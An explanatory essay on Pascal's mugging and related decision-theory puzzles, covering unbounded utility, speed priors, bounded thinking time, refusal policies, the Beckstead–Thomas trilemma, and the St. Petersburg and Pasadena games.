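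The reward that De Sabbata and colleagues use can teach a model to recognize unanswerable questions only if the trainers include some and mark "this can't be answered" as the correct response. The reward would then favour the chains of reasoning that reach this conclusion soonest. If every training question has an ordinary answer, the model gets no practice in giving up, and only the length penalty can stop it.

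When a model reasons longer about harder questions, whoever writes the questions partly controls how much computing time it uses. Outsiders can use this to make it reason for longer than the answer is worth. A rule that sets reasoning time based on the question can't fully prevent this, so a developer also needs a fixed upper limit that no question can change.

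## What is Pascal's mugging, and how does computation enter into it?

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Instead of the wager's infinite reward, the mugger makes a finite promise or threat large enough to make up for its tiny probability in an expected-utility calculation.

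### The threat and the promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. He is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he controls a much larger computer outside it.

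The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated powers, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. The mugger uses four arrows, and even 3^^^3, with three, has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to bargain. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep a promise at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses, because he thinks a man who might repay 100 livres is much less likely to repay 20,000.

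The mugger then claims that he can use magic to provide any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and would keep any promise he made, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. Pascal considers twice as many happy days twice as good, without limit, and doesn't care less about later ones. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in return for it. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

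Bostrom's Pascal loses because he states a probability before he hears the offer. His answer is consistent, although *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that no such probability can exist. The mugger might promise any of infinitely many amounts, and if each had the same chance of being paid, the chances would add up to infinity. That would be a contradiction if the mugger could pay only one of the amounts. But he might be a man who would pay whatever amount he promised, so the chances don't have to add up to 1. Still, Pascal didn't need to give the same probability for every offer. He could have said, as he did about the livres, that the chance falls as the promise grows.

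Yudkowsky's version is harder to escape because it starts from a general rule for assigning probabilities, under which the probability can't fall fast enough to offset the growing stakes. In a 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, he complains that Bostrom's number is too small to show this, because he would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers.

### Why payoffs outgrow probabilities

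The rule comes from Ray Solomonoff, who gave a mathematical form to the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. A hypothesis is a program that computes what happens in the world, and its prior probability (its probability before any evidence) halves with each extra bit of length. A hypothesis 20 bits longer than another therefore starts out about a million times less probable.

Suppose a program for a world with an honest mugger needs 1,000 bits, not counting the number of lives at stake. Its prior probability is about 10^−301. If the program had to spell out the number of lives in binary, each extra digit would roughly double the number and halve the probability, so the expected number of lives would stay about the same. The mugger can raise the expected number by choosing a large number that has a short description.

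If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100), the expected number saved is only about 10^−201. If he instead offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), and describing that number takes ten more bits, the probability falls to about 10^−304. But the expected number saved rises to 10 to the power of (10^100 − 304), which is practically a googolplex. To keep the expected number below one, the hypothesis would need a description of about 3 × 10^100 bits, but a googolplex can be written in a few symbols.

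Critics of the original wager point out that for every god who rewards belief there might be another who rewards disbelief, and because all the rewards are infinite, they can easily be argued to cancel out. Likewise, the mugger might kill the people only if he is paid. But finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match almost perfectly. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, while another replied that someone who opens with an outrageous claim to make money is not a typical speaker. Even if the two probabilities differ by only one part in 10^1,000, multiplying that difference by 3^^^^3 gives a result that outweighs everything the reasoner knows about ordinary life, whether it favours paying or refusing.

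Yudkowsky thought most people would laugh off the mugger, and said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. He worried more about an AI programmed to follow the calculation, because it would have no separate common sense for rejecting the answer.

### A sum that never settles

Refusing the mugger's offer leaves a second problem. The expected utility of any act depends on every possible outcome, including those no mugger has mentioned, and the sum may never converge, as in the earlier infinite sums.

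De Blanc (2007) proved this for a simple model in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. An agent gives its environment a number and gets a number back, which it values according to a utility function. The agent's hypotheses include every program that always gives an answer and fits the observations so far. De Blanc numbers the programs and assumes that their probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function of n, such as 2^−n.

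If payoffs have no upper limit, the highest payoff among the first n programs grows faster than any computable function of n, like the critical times in Radó's game with Turing machines. The probabilities shrink too slowly to offset this growth, so infinitely many programs have a payoff that is at least 1 when multiplied by the program's probability. The sum includes all of these terms, so it can't converge. Under these assumptions, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed limits.

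*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and chooses a policy for doing so. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, including the policy of never paying muggers. An agent in this model therefore can't use expected utility to choose any policy, including whether to hand over the wallet.

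The same prior doesn't cause this problem when the agent is only predicting what it will see. As *Pascal's Muggle* explains, a hypothesis can't give an observation a probability above 1, so unlikely hypotheses have little influence on the prediction. But a hypothesis can give an outcome any utility, so even an unlikely one can have a large influence on expected utility.

De Blanc considered bounded utility the simplest solution, but listed others. The agent could ignore some computable environments, or care about something other than its own perceptions, in which case his theorem wouldn't apply. It could also have an uncomputable utility function. For example, if it values a series of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the values are unbounded but their expectation is finite. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), some decision theorists instead keep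 unbounded utilities and rank the troublesome options without giving them numerical expected values.

### Penalizing worlds that take long to compute

A prior based on program length does not depend on how long the program runs. A program that simulates the 3^^^^3 people in the mugger's threat may be short, but it needs at least 3^^^^3 steps if simulating each person takes at least one. Several people have therefore proposed assigning lower probability to hypotheses whose worlds take longer to compute.

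One version, from an online discussion of the mugging, assumes that each step of a computation has a 1/R chance of making the whole process fail. This multiplies the length-based prior of a world that takes N steps by ((R − 1)/R)^N. If R is a billion, a world that takes a billion steps keeps about 37% of its prior probability, and one that takes 100 billion steps keeps about 4 × 10^−44 of it. If each life takes at least one step, the mugger's best offer is about R lives, and a much larger offer would be worth less.

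The proposal lets the reasoner estimate R from evidence, such as how long the universe is likely to last. But the mugger claims to have a computer outside the universe, where that evidence may not apply. If the reasoner assigns even a 2^−100 probability to R being as large as 3^^^^3, the penalty lowers the probability of the mugger's threat by a factor of only about 3 × 10^30. That factor is negligible compared with 3^^^^3, so the growth argument applies again, with R in place of the number of lives.

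Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior has no such parameter. He introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on a computer with limited resources. The best way is to divide time among the programs much as Levin search does, giving more to shorter ones. Observers inside one of these universes should expect their universe to be quick to compute, since the Programmer may never get to the slow ones.

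*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant in which a program of l bits that takes t steps has weight (2^−l)/t. Everything that no program can compute within t steps has a total prior probability of at most 1/t. If a world's value can't exceed the number of steps its program takes, each program contributes at most 2^−l to the expected value before any evidence, and these contributions add up to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because the probabilities of the slowest programs shrink faster than any computable function.

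Even if the expected value is finite, the reasoner may still pay, because the ordinary world may also take a long time to compute. Suppose it takes 10^120 steps, and the mugger's world needs a program d bits longer. However many lives he offers, the expected number of lives relative to the probability of the ordinary hypothesis is then at most 10^120 × 2^−d. If d is 1,000, this is about 10^−181 and she can ignore him. But if d is 300, it can be as high as 5 × 10^29. The penalty limits what the mugger can gain by naming larger numbers, but the reasoner still has to judge how complicated his story is.

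### Painted stars

In his original post, Yudkowsky considered a penalty on running time and called it "a hack that solves the problem", but doubted it was true. He asked whether we should think the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop if worlds that take less computing are more likely. A convincing backdrop would take far less computing than billions of real galaxies.

In Filan and colleagues' variant, halving a program's running time raises its probability as much as shortening it by one bit. If a program for a world with painted stars needs 50 extra bits to describe the backdrop but runs 2^60 times as fast, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as the program with real stars. Looking through a telescope wouldn't show which program is right, since both predict the same view. Yudkowsky goes further and asks whether he should believe that the universe is only a rough simulation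 of his own mind.

Schmidhuber accepts that, under the speed prior, nothing is truly random, because endless randomness would take too much computing. Even the moment a neutron decays should follow from a short, fast program, and he suggests that evidence for this is missing mainly because nobody has looked for it systematically. His argument has some force if a programmer with limited resources is running our universe. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the work needed to simulate a galaxy should affect whether the galaxy exists.

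### The cost of a world and the cost of thinking about it

Computing a world takes a different amount of time from thinking about it. Understanding the threat to kill 3^^^^3 people takes only a few seconds and doesn't require simulating a single victim. In chess, the thinking takes longer. A computer can play out a given list of moves almost instantly, but finding the best move may take more time than anyone has.

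A penalty on running time therefore changes how probable a hypothesis is, while a cap on thinking limits how long the reasoner spends on it. A person could adopt the penalty and still think about the mugger all night, or reject the penalty and stop thinking after a minute.

The penalty can even add to the reasoner's work. Filan and colleagues show that neither Schmidhuber's prior nor their variant can be computed in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Their methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, and predictors using them learn well when a program can generate the sequence in polynomial time. The number of errors they make then grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

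### Other replies

Bounded utility stops the mugger by limiting what he can offer. Suppose nothing is worth more than 20 billion units of utility to an agent, and the mugger asks for something worth 20 to her. However much he promises, she should refuse unless she thinks he has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of delivering the maximum. Bounding utility also guarantees that expected utilities converge. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent who reached her limit would have no reason to do anything more, and that a limit high enough to prevent this might leave her vulnerable to muggers. A utility function that approaches its limit without reaching it avoids the first problem, but she would still care very little about saving another billion lives once the numbers were large enough.

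The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty for claims of influence over many people. If N people's lives depend on one person's choice, very few people can be in that position, so the chance of being the one who chooses should be roughly 1/N. Multiplying N lives by this chance cancels the N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to provide better evidence.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a strange consequence of this. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and, when his victim doubts him, tears open the sky. She still refuses, because her prior probability that he is telling the truth is one in a googolplex, and she would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome it. A malfunction in her brain would always be a more likely explanation for what she saw. She would also have to reject a well-supported theory of physics if it implied that humanity could one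 day create a googolplex people.

The penalty causes less trouble with smaller numbers. Yudkowsky estimates that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, all depending on the hundred billion people who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10^−68, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it. He finds the penalty unsatisfying, but sees no better option than combining it with a complexity penalty.

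Perhaps the simplest reply is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the danger with someone who ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. She will agree to a game with a twenty-sided die in which she wins a cent on 19 faces and loses everything she owns on the other. If she keeps playing, she is more likely than not to be ruined within 14 rolls.

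With a threshold of 10^−20, she would probably never live long enough to be ruined this way, but the rule would still depend on how she describes the possibilities. If she tosses a coin 100 times, each exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 10^−30, so she would have to treat every sequence as impossible.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) avoids a fixed threshold by using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. By itself, this rule gives little guidance on most gambles. But Tarsney shows that if a person is already uncertain enough about how much value the world will contain, many gambles with a higher expected value dominate their alternatives. She must then accept those gambles, but she may still refuse one whose advantage depends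 on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff.

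## Does limiting thinking time stop the mugger?

A limit on thinking time doesn't stop Pascal's mugger by itself, because the calculation in favour of paying him takes only a few seconds. The reasoner must combine the limit with another rule, such as estimating expected utility from a few imagined outcomes or refusing any offer they can't check in time.

Suppose the mugger asks for 5 units of utility and promises 10^30 in return. The reasoner assigns a probability of 10^−20 to receiving the 10^30 if she hands over the 5, and each step of thought reduces her utility by 1. Refusing has a utility of 0. Accepting has an expected utility of 10^−20 × 10^30 − 5, which is just under 10 billion. Refusing would be better only if the probability were below 5 × 10^−30.

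### Imagining a few possible worlds

In 2014, a participant in an online discussion argued that the mugging can't harm an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent can't add up the results of an action in every possible world. It should instead pick a limited number of worlds at random, with more likely worlds picked more often, and choose the action that does best on average in that sample.

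If the reasoner draws a million worlds, the chance that the mugger delivers in at least one of them is about 10^−14. If he delivers in none of them, paying loses her 5, so she refuses. The mugger can't improve his chances by promising more, because how often she draws a world depends only on its probability. Sampling also works for the earlier example of 100 coin tosses, because every sample contains some sequence of heads and tails.

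The sample average is meant to approximate expected utility, though, and expected utility favours paying. In the rare samples that include the mugger's world, it counts as one world in a million, so she estimates the value of paying at about 10^24. Her estimates average the correct 10 billion across all possible samples, even though almost every one of them is −5. With 10^20 draws, she would have a 63% chance of including the mugger's world, and would then pay. So she becomes easier to mug as her computer improves, which is odd if refusing is the right answer. The proposer was content that a realistic agent would almost never give in.

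Small samples also miss ordinary dangers. A reasoner who draws 100 worlds has a 90% chance of overlooking a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu make the same point with Russian roulette in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They assign a value of 1 to surviving and −10^9 to dying. Someone who samples outcomes by their probability needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of declining to play. She needs almost 700,000 samples for even a 50% chance of noticing an equally bad disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, although taking that risk lowers her expected value by about 1,000.

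Lieder and colleagues therefore propose utility-weighted sampling, in which the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by the size of the gain or loss. To correct for imagining extreme outcomes too often, the reasoner gives an imagined outcome less weight the larger its gain or loss. In Russian roulette, a single sample brings death to mind more than 99.99% of the time. For the one-in-a-million disaster, a single sample is enough at least 99.85% of the time.

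This efficient method makes the reasoner vulnerable to the mugger again. His promise has a sampling weight of 10^−20 × 10^30, or 10 billion, while the near-certain loss of 5 has a weight of 5. She will imagine him keeping his promise in all but one of every two billion draws, so she will pay. The correction doesn't help, because it only reweights the outcomes she imagines relative to one another. If he keeps his promise in all of them, she estimates the value of paying at 10^30, which is 10^20 times too high.

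Another part of the model changes this result. Lieder and colleagues assume that the brain can represent values only within a limited range, so it shrinks the values in each situation to fit, and random noise blurs them. On a scale that stretches to 10^30, a loss of 5 becomes 5 × 10^−30. If the noise is about a hundredth of the scale, the ordinary outcome seems far more important than a loss of 5 really is, so she hardly ever imagines the mugger delivering. But the noise also hides whether the ordinary outcome is a loss or a gain, so she pays about half the time.

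Real people seem to combine both kinds of sampling. In an experiment reported in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who had learned the odds by experience chose as if rare outcomes happened less often than they did. The effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, but rarity had more influence than extremity. Lieder and colleagues asked 78 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme an event seemed, the more they tended to overestimate how common it was. Their average estimate for murder was about 160 times the true figure, while they underestimated moving house by half.

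Both experiments concern events that people have lived through or heard about. Nobody remembers a mugger who produced 10^30 units of anything, so people who sample from memory will leave out that possibility, however much he promises. They will also leave out any disaster that has never happened.

### Stopping when thought no longer pays

A reasoner could instead follow the rule that Callaway and colleagues restate, which is to stop thinking once no further computation has a positive value. In the example, paying the mugger then looks like the best action.

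She will also reach it quickly. If the mugger is honest, she would pay anyway, so perfect information could help her only by revealing that he is lying, which would save her 5. By the bound Hay and colleagues proved, the best policy therefore takes at most five steps on average.

Even five steps may be too many, because a step is useful only if it could change her mind. Refusing would become the better choice only if the evidence lowered the chance that he is honest by a factor of two billion. Suppose she can telephone someone who knows the mugger and always exposes him if he is lying. She should still ignore a report that he is lying unless the chance of getting that report about an honest mugger is less than one in two billion. The chance is far higher than that, because she might dial a wrong number.

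If the mugger raises his promise to 10^40, perfect information is still worth only 5, but the evidence against him has to be 10 billion times stronger. A larger promise therefore gives her less reason to think before paying.

The calculation still favours paying even if she doubts her figure of 10^−20, which is little more than a guess. A person with a few minutes to think can't tell a chance of 10^−20 from one of 10^−40. But if she thinks the two are equally likely to be correct, the average is 5 × 10^−21, and paying is still worth about 5 billion. Almost all of that average comes from the higher figure, so she would have to be almost certain that it is wrong to justify refusing.

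So far, paying has been the only way to get the vast payoff. But some being might instead reward people who refuse muggers. Suppose the total chance that the payoff depends on her choice is still 10^−20, but she is unsure which choice would bring it. Her best choice without further thought, and the limit on her average number of steps, then depend on how likely it is that paying is the right one:

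| Chance that paying, not refusing, brings the payoff | Best choice without further thought | Most steps worth taking, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Pay | 5 |
| 60% | Pay | 4 billion |
| 50% | Refuse | 5 billion |
| 40% | Refuse | 4 billion |
| 0% | Refuse | 0 |

In the evenly balanced case, the enormous payoffs cancel and leave only the loss of 5, so a reasoner who had to decide at once would refuse. But perfect information is now worth 5 billion, since half the time she would learn that she should pay and collect the payoff. At one step a second, 5 billion steps take 158 years.

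That number is a ceiling, and she would come near it only if she kept finding new evidence by thinking. But very weak evidence is enough to keep her going. Suppose one step of thought will shift the balance to 51% against 49%, and is equally likely to shift it either way. If it shifts towards paying, she gains about 200 million by switching, so the step is worth about 100 million before she takes it, and she loses 1 by taking it. The mugger has taken up her time even though he hasn't got her money, and he can raise the ceiling to 5 × 10^19 steps by promising 10^40.

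Her time may be worth more than 1 a step if she has better things to think about. If thinking about another question is worth 100 million a step, the mugger can expect at most 50 steps on average. But a question can be worth that much only if its stakes are enormous too, so she would still spend her afternoon on a long shot.

### Refusing whatever is still unchecked

A reasoner who wants to keep her money without thinking for long can set a time limit and refuse if she hasn't finished by then. Suppose she gives every stranger's offer ten minutes. The calculation that favours paying takes ten seconds, so the limit doesn't interrupt it. The limit matters only if she counts some longer question as unfinished, such as whether 10^−20 is the right probability. That question will probably still be open after ten minutes, because the mugger's story gives her plenty to examine.

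When her time runs out, her decision depends on what she does by default. If she acts on her current best estimate, she pays. If she keeps her money unless she has established that the offer is sound, she refuses. She would refuse whether she stopped after a minute or a year, so the refusal comes from the default, and the time limit only shortens her deliberation.

The default also has to specify a result, such as keeping her money. "Do nothing" is not enough, because the mugger might arrange for her bank to send him 5 tomorrow unless she cancels the payment. If her default is to keep her money, she will cancel it.

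This policy works well as a defence against exploiters. A liar who knows that she will refuse has no reason to approach her, while someone with a reputation for paying will attract many liars. Computer security specialists follow a similar principle, which they call limiting the attack surface. A program that deals with unknown and possibly hostile programs accepts only simple requests that it can easily check, so it avoids many tricks but loses some good opportunities.

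But liars do too little damage to change the result of the expected-utility calculation. Suppose a reputation for paying attracts 1,000 liars a year, who take 5,000 in total. If the chance of meeting an honest mugger that year is still 10^−20, paying everyone has an expected gain of nearly 10 billion. It would take about two billion liars a year to outweigh that gain, and the honest mugger could promise more. A reasoner with savings of 1,000 who pays everyone will be penniless after 200 muggers, with a chance of about 2 × 10^−18 that any of them kept their promise. Most people would consider this a decisive reason to refuse, but it is a reason to depart from expected utility, and it doesn't come from the time limit.

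Thorstad holds that acts and methods need separate assessments, so one could say that refusing by policy is the rational method even if paying is the rational act. That would explain why the mugger's target finds his arithmetic compelling but doesn't want to become a person who acts on it. But this explanation works only if she doesn't use the same arithmetic to assess methods. If she compares the two policies by their expected utility over her lifetime, the policy of paying comes out higher.

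A refusal policy can include a condition for reopening the question. Someone who can produce 10^30 units of utility can easily produce 10, so she could ask the mugger to hand over 10 first and take his 5 out of that. An honest mugger would lose almost nothing by agreeing, while a liar would lose 5. This is a better test than examining his story because it takes her no time and doesn't require her to judge claims about magic. The mugger may reply that his powers work only after payment, in which case she walks away under the policy.

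### The bets that nobody offers

The refusal policy resembles the rule of treating small probabilities as zero, which critics attack by showing how to exploit people who follow it. In the game with a twenty-sided die described earlier, someone who ignores every probability of 1/20 or less soon loses everything she owns. In a stricter version, her loss doesn't depend on luck. She holds twenty tickets, one for each face of the die, and the winning ticket pays €20. If she values the tickets separately, each seems worthless to her because it has only a 1/20 chance of winning. She will therefore sell all twenty for a cent each, giving up a certain €20 for 20 cents.

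Philosophers call this kind of trap a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves her worse off for certain. Two replies are that she could look ahead to where the trades lead, or make a plan and stick to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends such arguments against both replies. Foresight blocks the standard version, but other versions work against people who use it, and resolutely sticking to a plan has its own problems once its defenders spell out what it involves. Those problems matter here because refusing the mugger is a plan of that sort. When he makes his offer, the reasoner has to turn down something that she calculates she should accept.

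People who dislike money-pump arguments often say they would simply decline to play. This answer is better than it sounds, because someone who learns how a person makes decisions and then offers her a strange bet has probably designed it to beat her. If she knows that she handles probabilities imperfectly, she can sensibly treat the offer itself as evidence that she would lose, and refuse without finding the flaw. The twenty-sided die example still shows that her rule is imperfect, but she can avoid the loss by refusing such bets.

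She can't avoid risks from the weather. Suppose she owns a €200,000 house on a low-lying coast, and each year there is a 1/20 chance of a hurricane that would destroy it. Government-subsidized insurance costs €2,000 a year, and without it she loses €10,000 a year on average. If she treats 1/20 as zero, she won't buy insurance, and over 30 years she has a 79% chance of losing the house at least once. This can happen without anyone exploiting her decision rule, and she can't decline to bet, because going without insurance is a bet that no hurricane will come.

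The policy of refusing suspicious offers passes this test if she applies it only to people who stand to gain from her decision. She can then turn the mugger away and still insure her house. This deals with the mugger but doesn't solve the problem of unlikely, enormous outcomes. If she discovers by herself that an action has a 10^−20 chance of producing 10^30, the policy doesn't apply, because no one is making her an offer. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* separates the two problems, treating the mugging partly as a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs and partly as a question of how to handle events with a low probability and a high payoff.

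The restriction is also hard to apply. An engineer who warns that a dam may fail might earn a fee for repairing it, and a canvasser who urges her to vote wants his party to win. If she ignored everyone who stood to gain, she would miss true warnings. She can reasonably give no weight to the fact that they are asking, and consider whatever evidence she can get without relying on them.

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives voting and safety engineering as examples of decisions in which small probabilities should count. Suppose a vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would benefit each of 50 million people by $100. The voter's own expected benefit is a hundredth of a cent, but the expected benefit to everyone is $5,000. Someone who dismissed every one-in-a-million chance as a mugging would lose this reason to vote, so a threshold for ignoring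 probabilities has to be low enough that such chances still count. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, people have argued a lot about how to respond to Pascal's muggings but comparatively little about where a principled threshold would lie.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

A proof in decision theory explains why a threshold without odd consequences is so hard to find. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a thought experiment in which God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. After an hour and 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000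 years that works with a probability of less than 10^−21, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of such prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. On a reckless theory, any sure thing, however good, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large finite gain. On a timid theory, there are cases in which no increase in the size of a payoff could make up for a slight fall in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

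The proof starts with a sure payoff and lowers its probability slightly. Unless the theory is timid, some larger payoff more than makes up for the change. Repeating this step can make the probability as small as you like. If the theory is transitive, the final long shot is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

Limiting thinking time doesn't stop the mugger. A reasoner who maximizes expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, is reckless even if she stops thinking and acts on her current best estimate. Each of the devil's trades takes only a moment to assess. After about 46,000 trades, she will reach the mugger's probability of 10^−20 without doing any difficult calculations.

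She stops much earlier if the whole conversation has a time limit and she keeps her current ticket by default when time runs out. The devil makes about 14 offers a second, so a one-minute limit ends the trading after about 833 trades, leaving her with a 43% chance of 10^833 years. If he made one offer a second, she would stop after 60 trades with a 94% chance of 10^60 years. Both results are far better than dying that night. But the stopping point depends on how fast the devil talks, and she turns down the 834th trade although it is just as good a bargain as the 833rd. She is timid if her refusal reflects what she thinks the tickets are worth. If she refuses only because the minute is up, she has no view about their worth, and the devil can resume trading with her the next day.

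The reasoner who draws a million possible worlds can fail in two ways. If she draws one sample and uses it all evening, she accepts trades as long as her ticket wins in at least one sampled world, which will be for roughly 14,000 trades. She then rejects the trade that would remove the last win, however many years it offers, so she is timid. If she draws a new sample for every choice, she is inconsistent. She would gladly swap the sure year for the ticket at trade 12,000, because that ticket nearly always wins somewhere in her sample. At trade 20,000 her sample almost never contains a win, so the tickets look equally worthless and she has no reason to resist further trades. Yet she would give up any of these tickets to get the sure year back.

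A reasoner who ignores small probabilities directly, rather than through sampling, faces the earlier problem that her choice depends on how she describes the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having her rank outcomes from worst to best and set aside the extremes at both ends, using them only to break ties. If the threshold is 10^−5, for instance, she sets aside the best outcomes whose combined probability is below 10^−5 and does the same with the worst.

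Under this version, we would refuse the mugger in our example, since his promise lies far out in the best extreme. But the rule is timid in an especially odd way. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. And just above the threshold, the rule is as reckless as before. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff is still better than any guaranteed payoff. A mugger who understood the rule would therefore try to make his story more believable instead of promising more, though that is harder.

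Timidity also causes problems in cases without muggers. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives, but one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. Almost anyone would prefer the improved machine. Each further change multiplies the lives saved by ten, but saves one fewer person if the machine malfunctions. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. A theory that is timid here implies that the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse. If the theory is also transitive, it implies that at least one change was not an improvement, even though that change saved ten times as many people in 99 cases out of 100 and lost one person in the other.

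One drawback of recklessness is that it makes a person easier to mug. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff. If she would accept a tiny chance of a long enough finite life, she should accept the same chance of an endless one. The mugger then doesn't need to work out how large a promise would outweigh her doubts. He can promise her an endless life, and she will refuse only if she gives his promise a probability of exactly zero.

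Beckstead and Thomas do not choose among the three properties. They also say they are not committed to the view that a person should always choose the best prospect, which leaves some room for refusing the mugger as a policy even if paying him would be the better prospect.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post written in response to their paper, goes further and argues that formal decision theory is a tool people managed without for almost all of history and can sometimes violate without being irrational. On this view, if the theory gives bad results when values are huge, the fault lies with the theory. A cap with refusal as its default is one way to apply this view, since it lets a person use expected utility to choose insurance but ignore it when a stranger makes an offer involving numbers like 10^30. She can then refuse without finding an error in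 his calculation. But she still needs some way to recognize when the theory fails, and if she ever ranks all of the devil's tickets consistently, her ranking will be either reckless or timid.

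## Do limits help with other arguments that seem to have no end?

Limits on thinking help against persuasive arguments that a reasoner can't check, and against some threats that work only on people who think them through. They help less with an endless sum, because the stopping point determines the answer. When an argument is endless because it looks ever further into the future, a limit lets the reasoner act, but it is hard to show that she acts well.

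### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli devised in 1713, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, she wins €2^n. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds €1 to her expected winnings, and the total grows without limit, like the earlier infinite sum. Someone who maximizes expected winnings should give everything she owns to play once, although seven times out of eight she would win €8 or less.

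A reasoner who adds the terms one by one and stops after 30 will value the game at €30. If she has time for 60 terms, she will value it at €60, so the cap determines her valuation. Lack of time doesn't justify stopping, because anyone who has added three terms can see that the rest are the same. Her line of thought has already reached the conclusion that the sum is infinite. By stopping at 30, she ignores outcomes with a combined probability of about one in a billion, and she needs some other reason for doing that.

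Facts about the game can supply a better reason. A casino with 2^30 (about a billion) euros can't pay the full prize if the first head comes after toss 30. If it pays out everything it has in that case, the game is worth €31. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon argued for a limit based on human behaviour. He reasoned that a man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, then about 1 in 10,000, so people could ignore anything less likely. By that standard the game is worth €13.

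Another solution is to assume that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the game has a finite price. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize for a first head on toss n is e^(2^n), the later terms again add about 1 unit of utility each, and a cap again determines the total.

A cap can be misleading even when the running total settles down. In the Pasadena game, a first head on toss n wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses the same amount if n is even. The expected value is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on. The running total is 0.68 after 30 terms and approaches 0.69. If the reasoner instead adds two gains for every loss, the total approaches 1.04, and she can reach any total by changing the order. Standard decision theory gives no principled way to choose the order, so a stable running total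 is no evidence that she has found the game's value.

Some versions of the problem have no endless sum. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) describes one adapted from the philosopher Bradley Monton. A woman expects to die in 1,000 days. She can bring that date forward in return for a coin-tossing bet. If the first head comes on toss n, she lives 2^n days past the new date. The tossing stops after 1,000 tosses, and if there has been no head, she gets 2^1,000 days. The expected gain is 1,001 days, so if she values every day equally, she should give up 999 of her 1,000 days to play. She would then have a 7/8 chance of living fewer than ten more days. As with the mugger's offer, the calculation is too short for a time limit to protect her.

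### Clueless about the distant future

Thorstad and Mogensen are mainly concerned with ordinary choices, whose consequences also have no obvious end. Someone who gets up early may do more work, and has a tiny chance of writing a book that people read for as long as they have read Plato's *Republic*. Humanity could last for 100 trillion years. Some philosophers conclude that effects on the far future account for most of the expected value of most choices, a view Thorstad and Mogensen call ex ante axiological longtermism.

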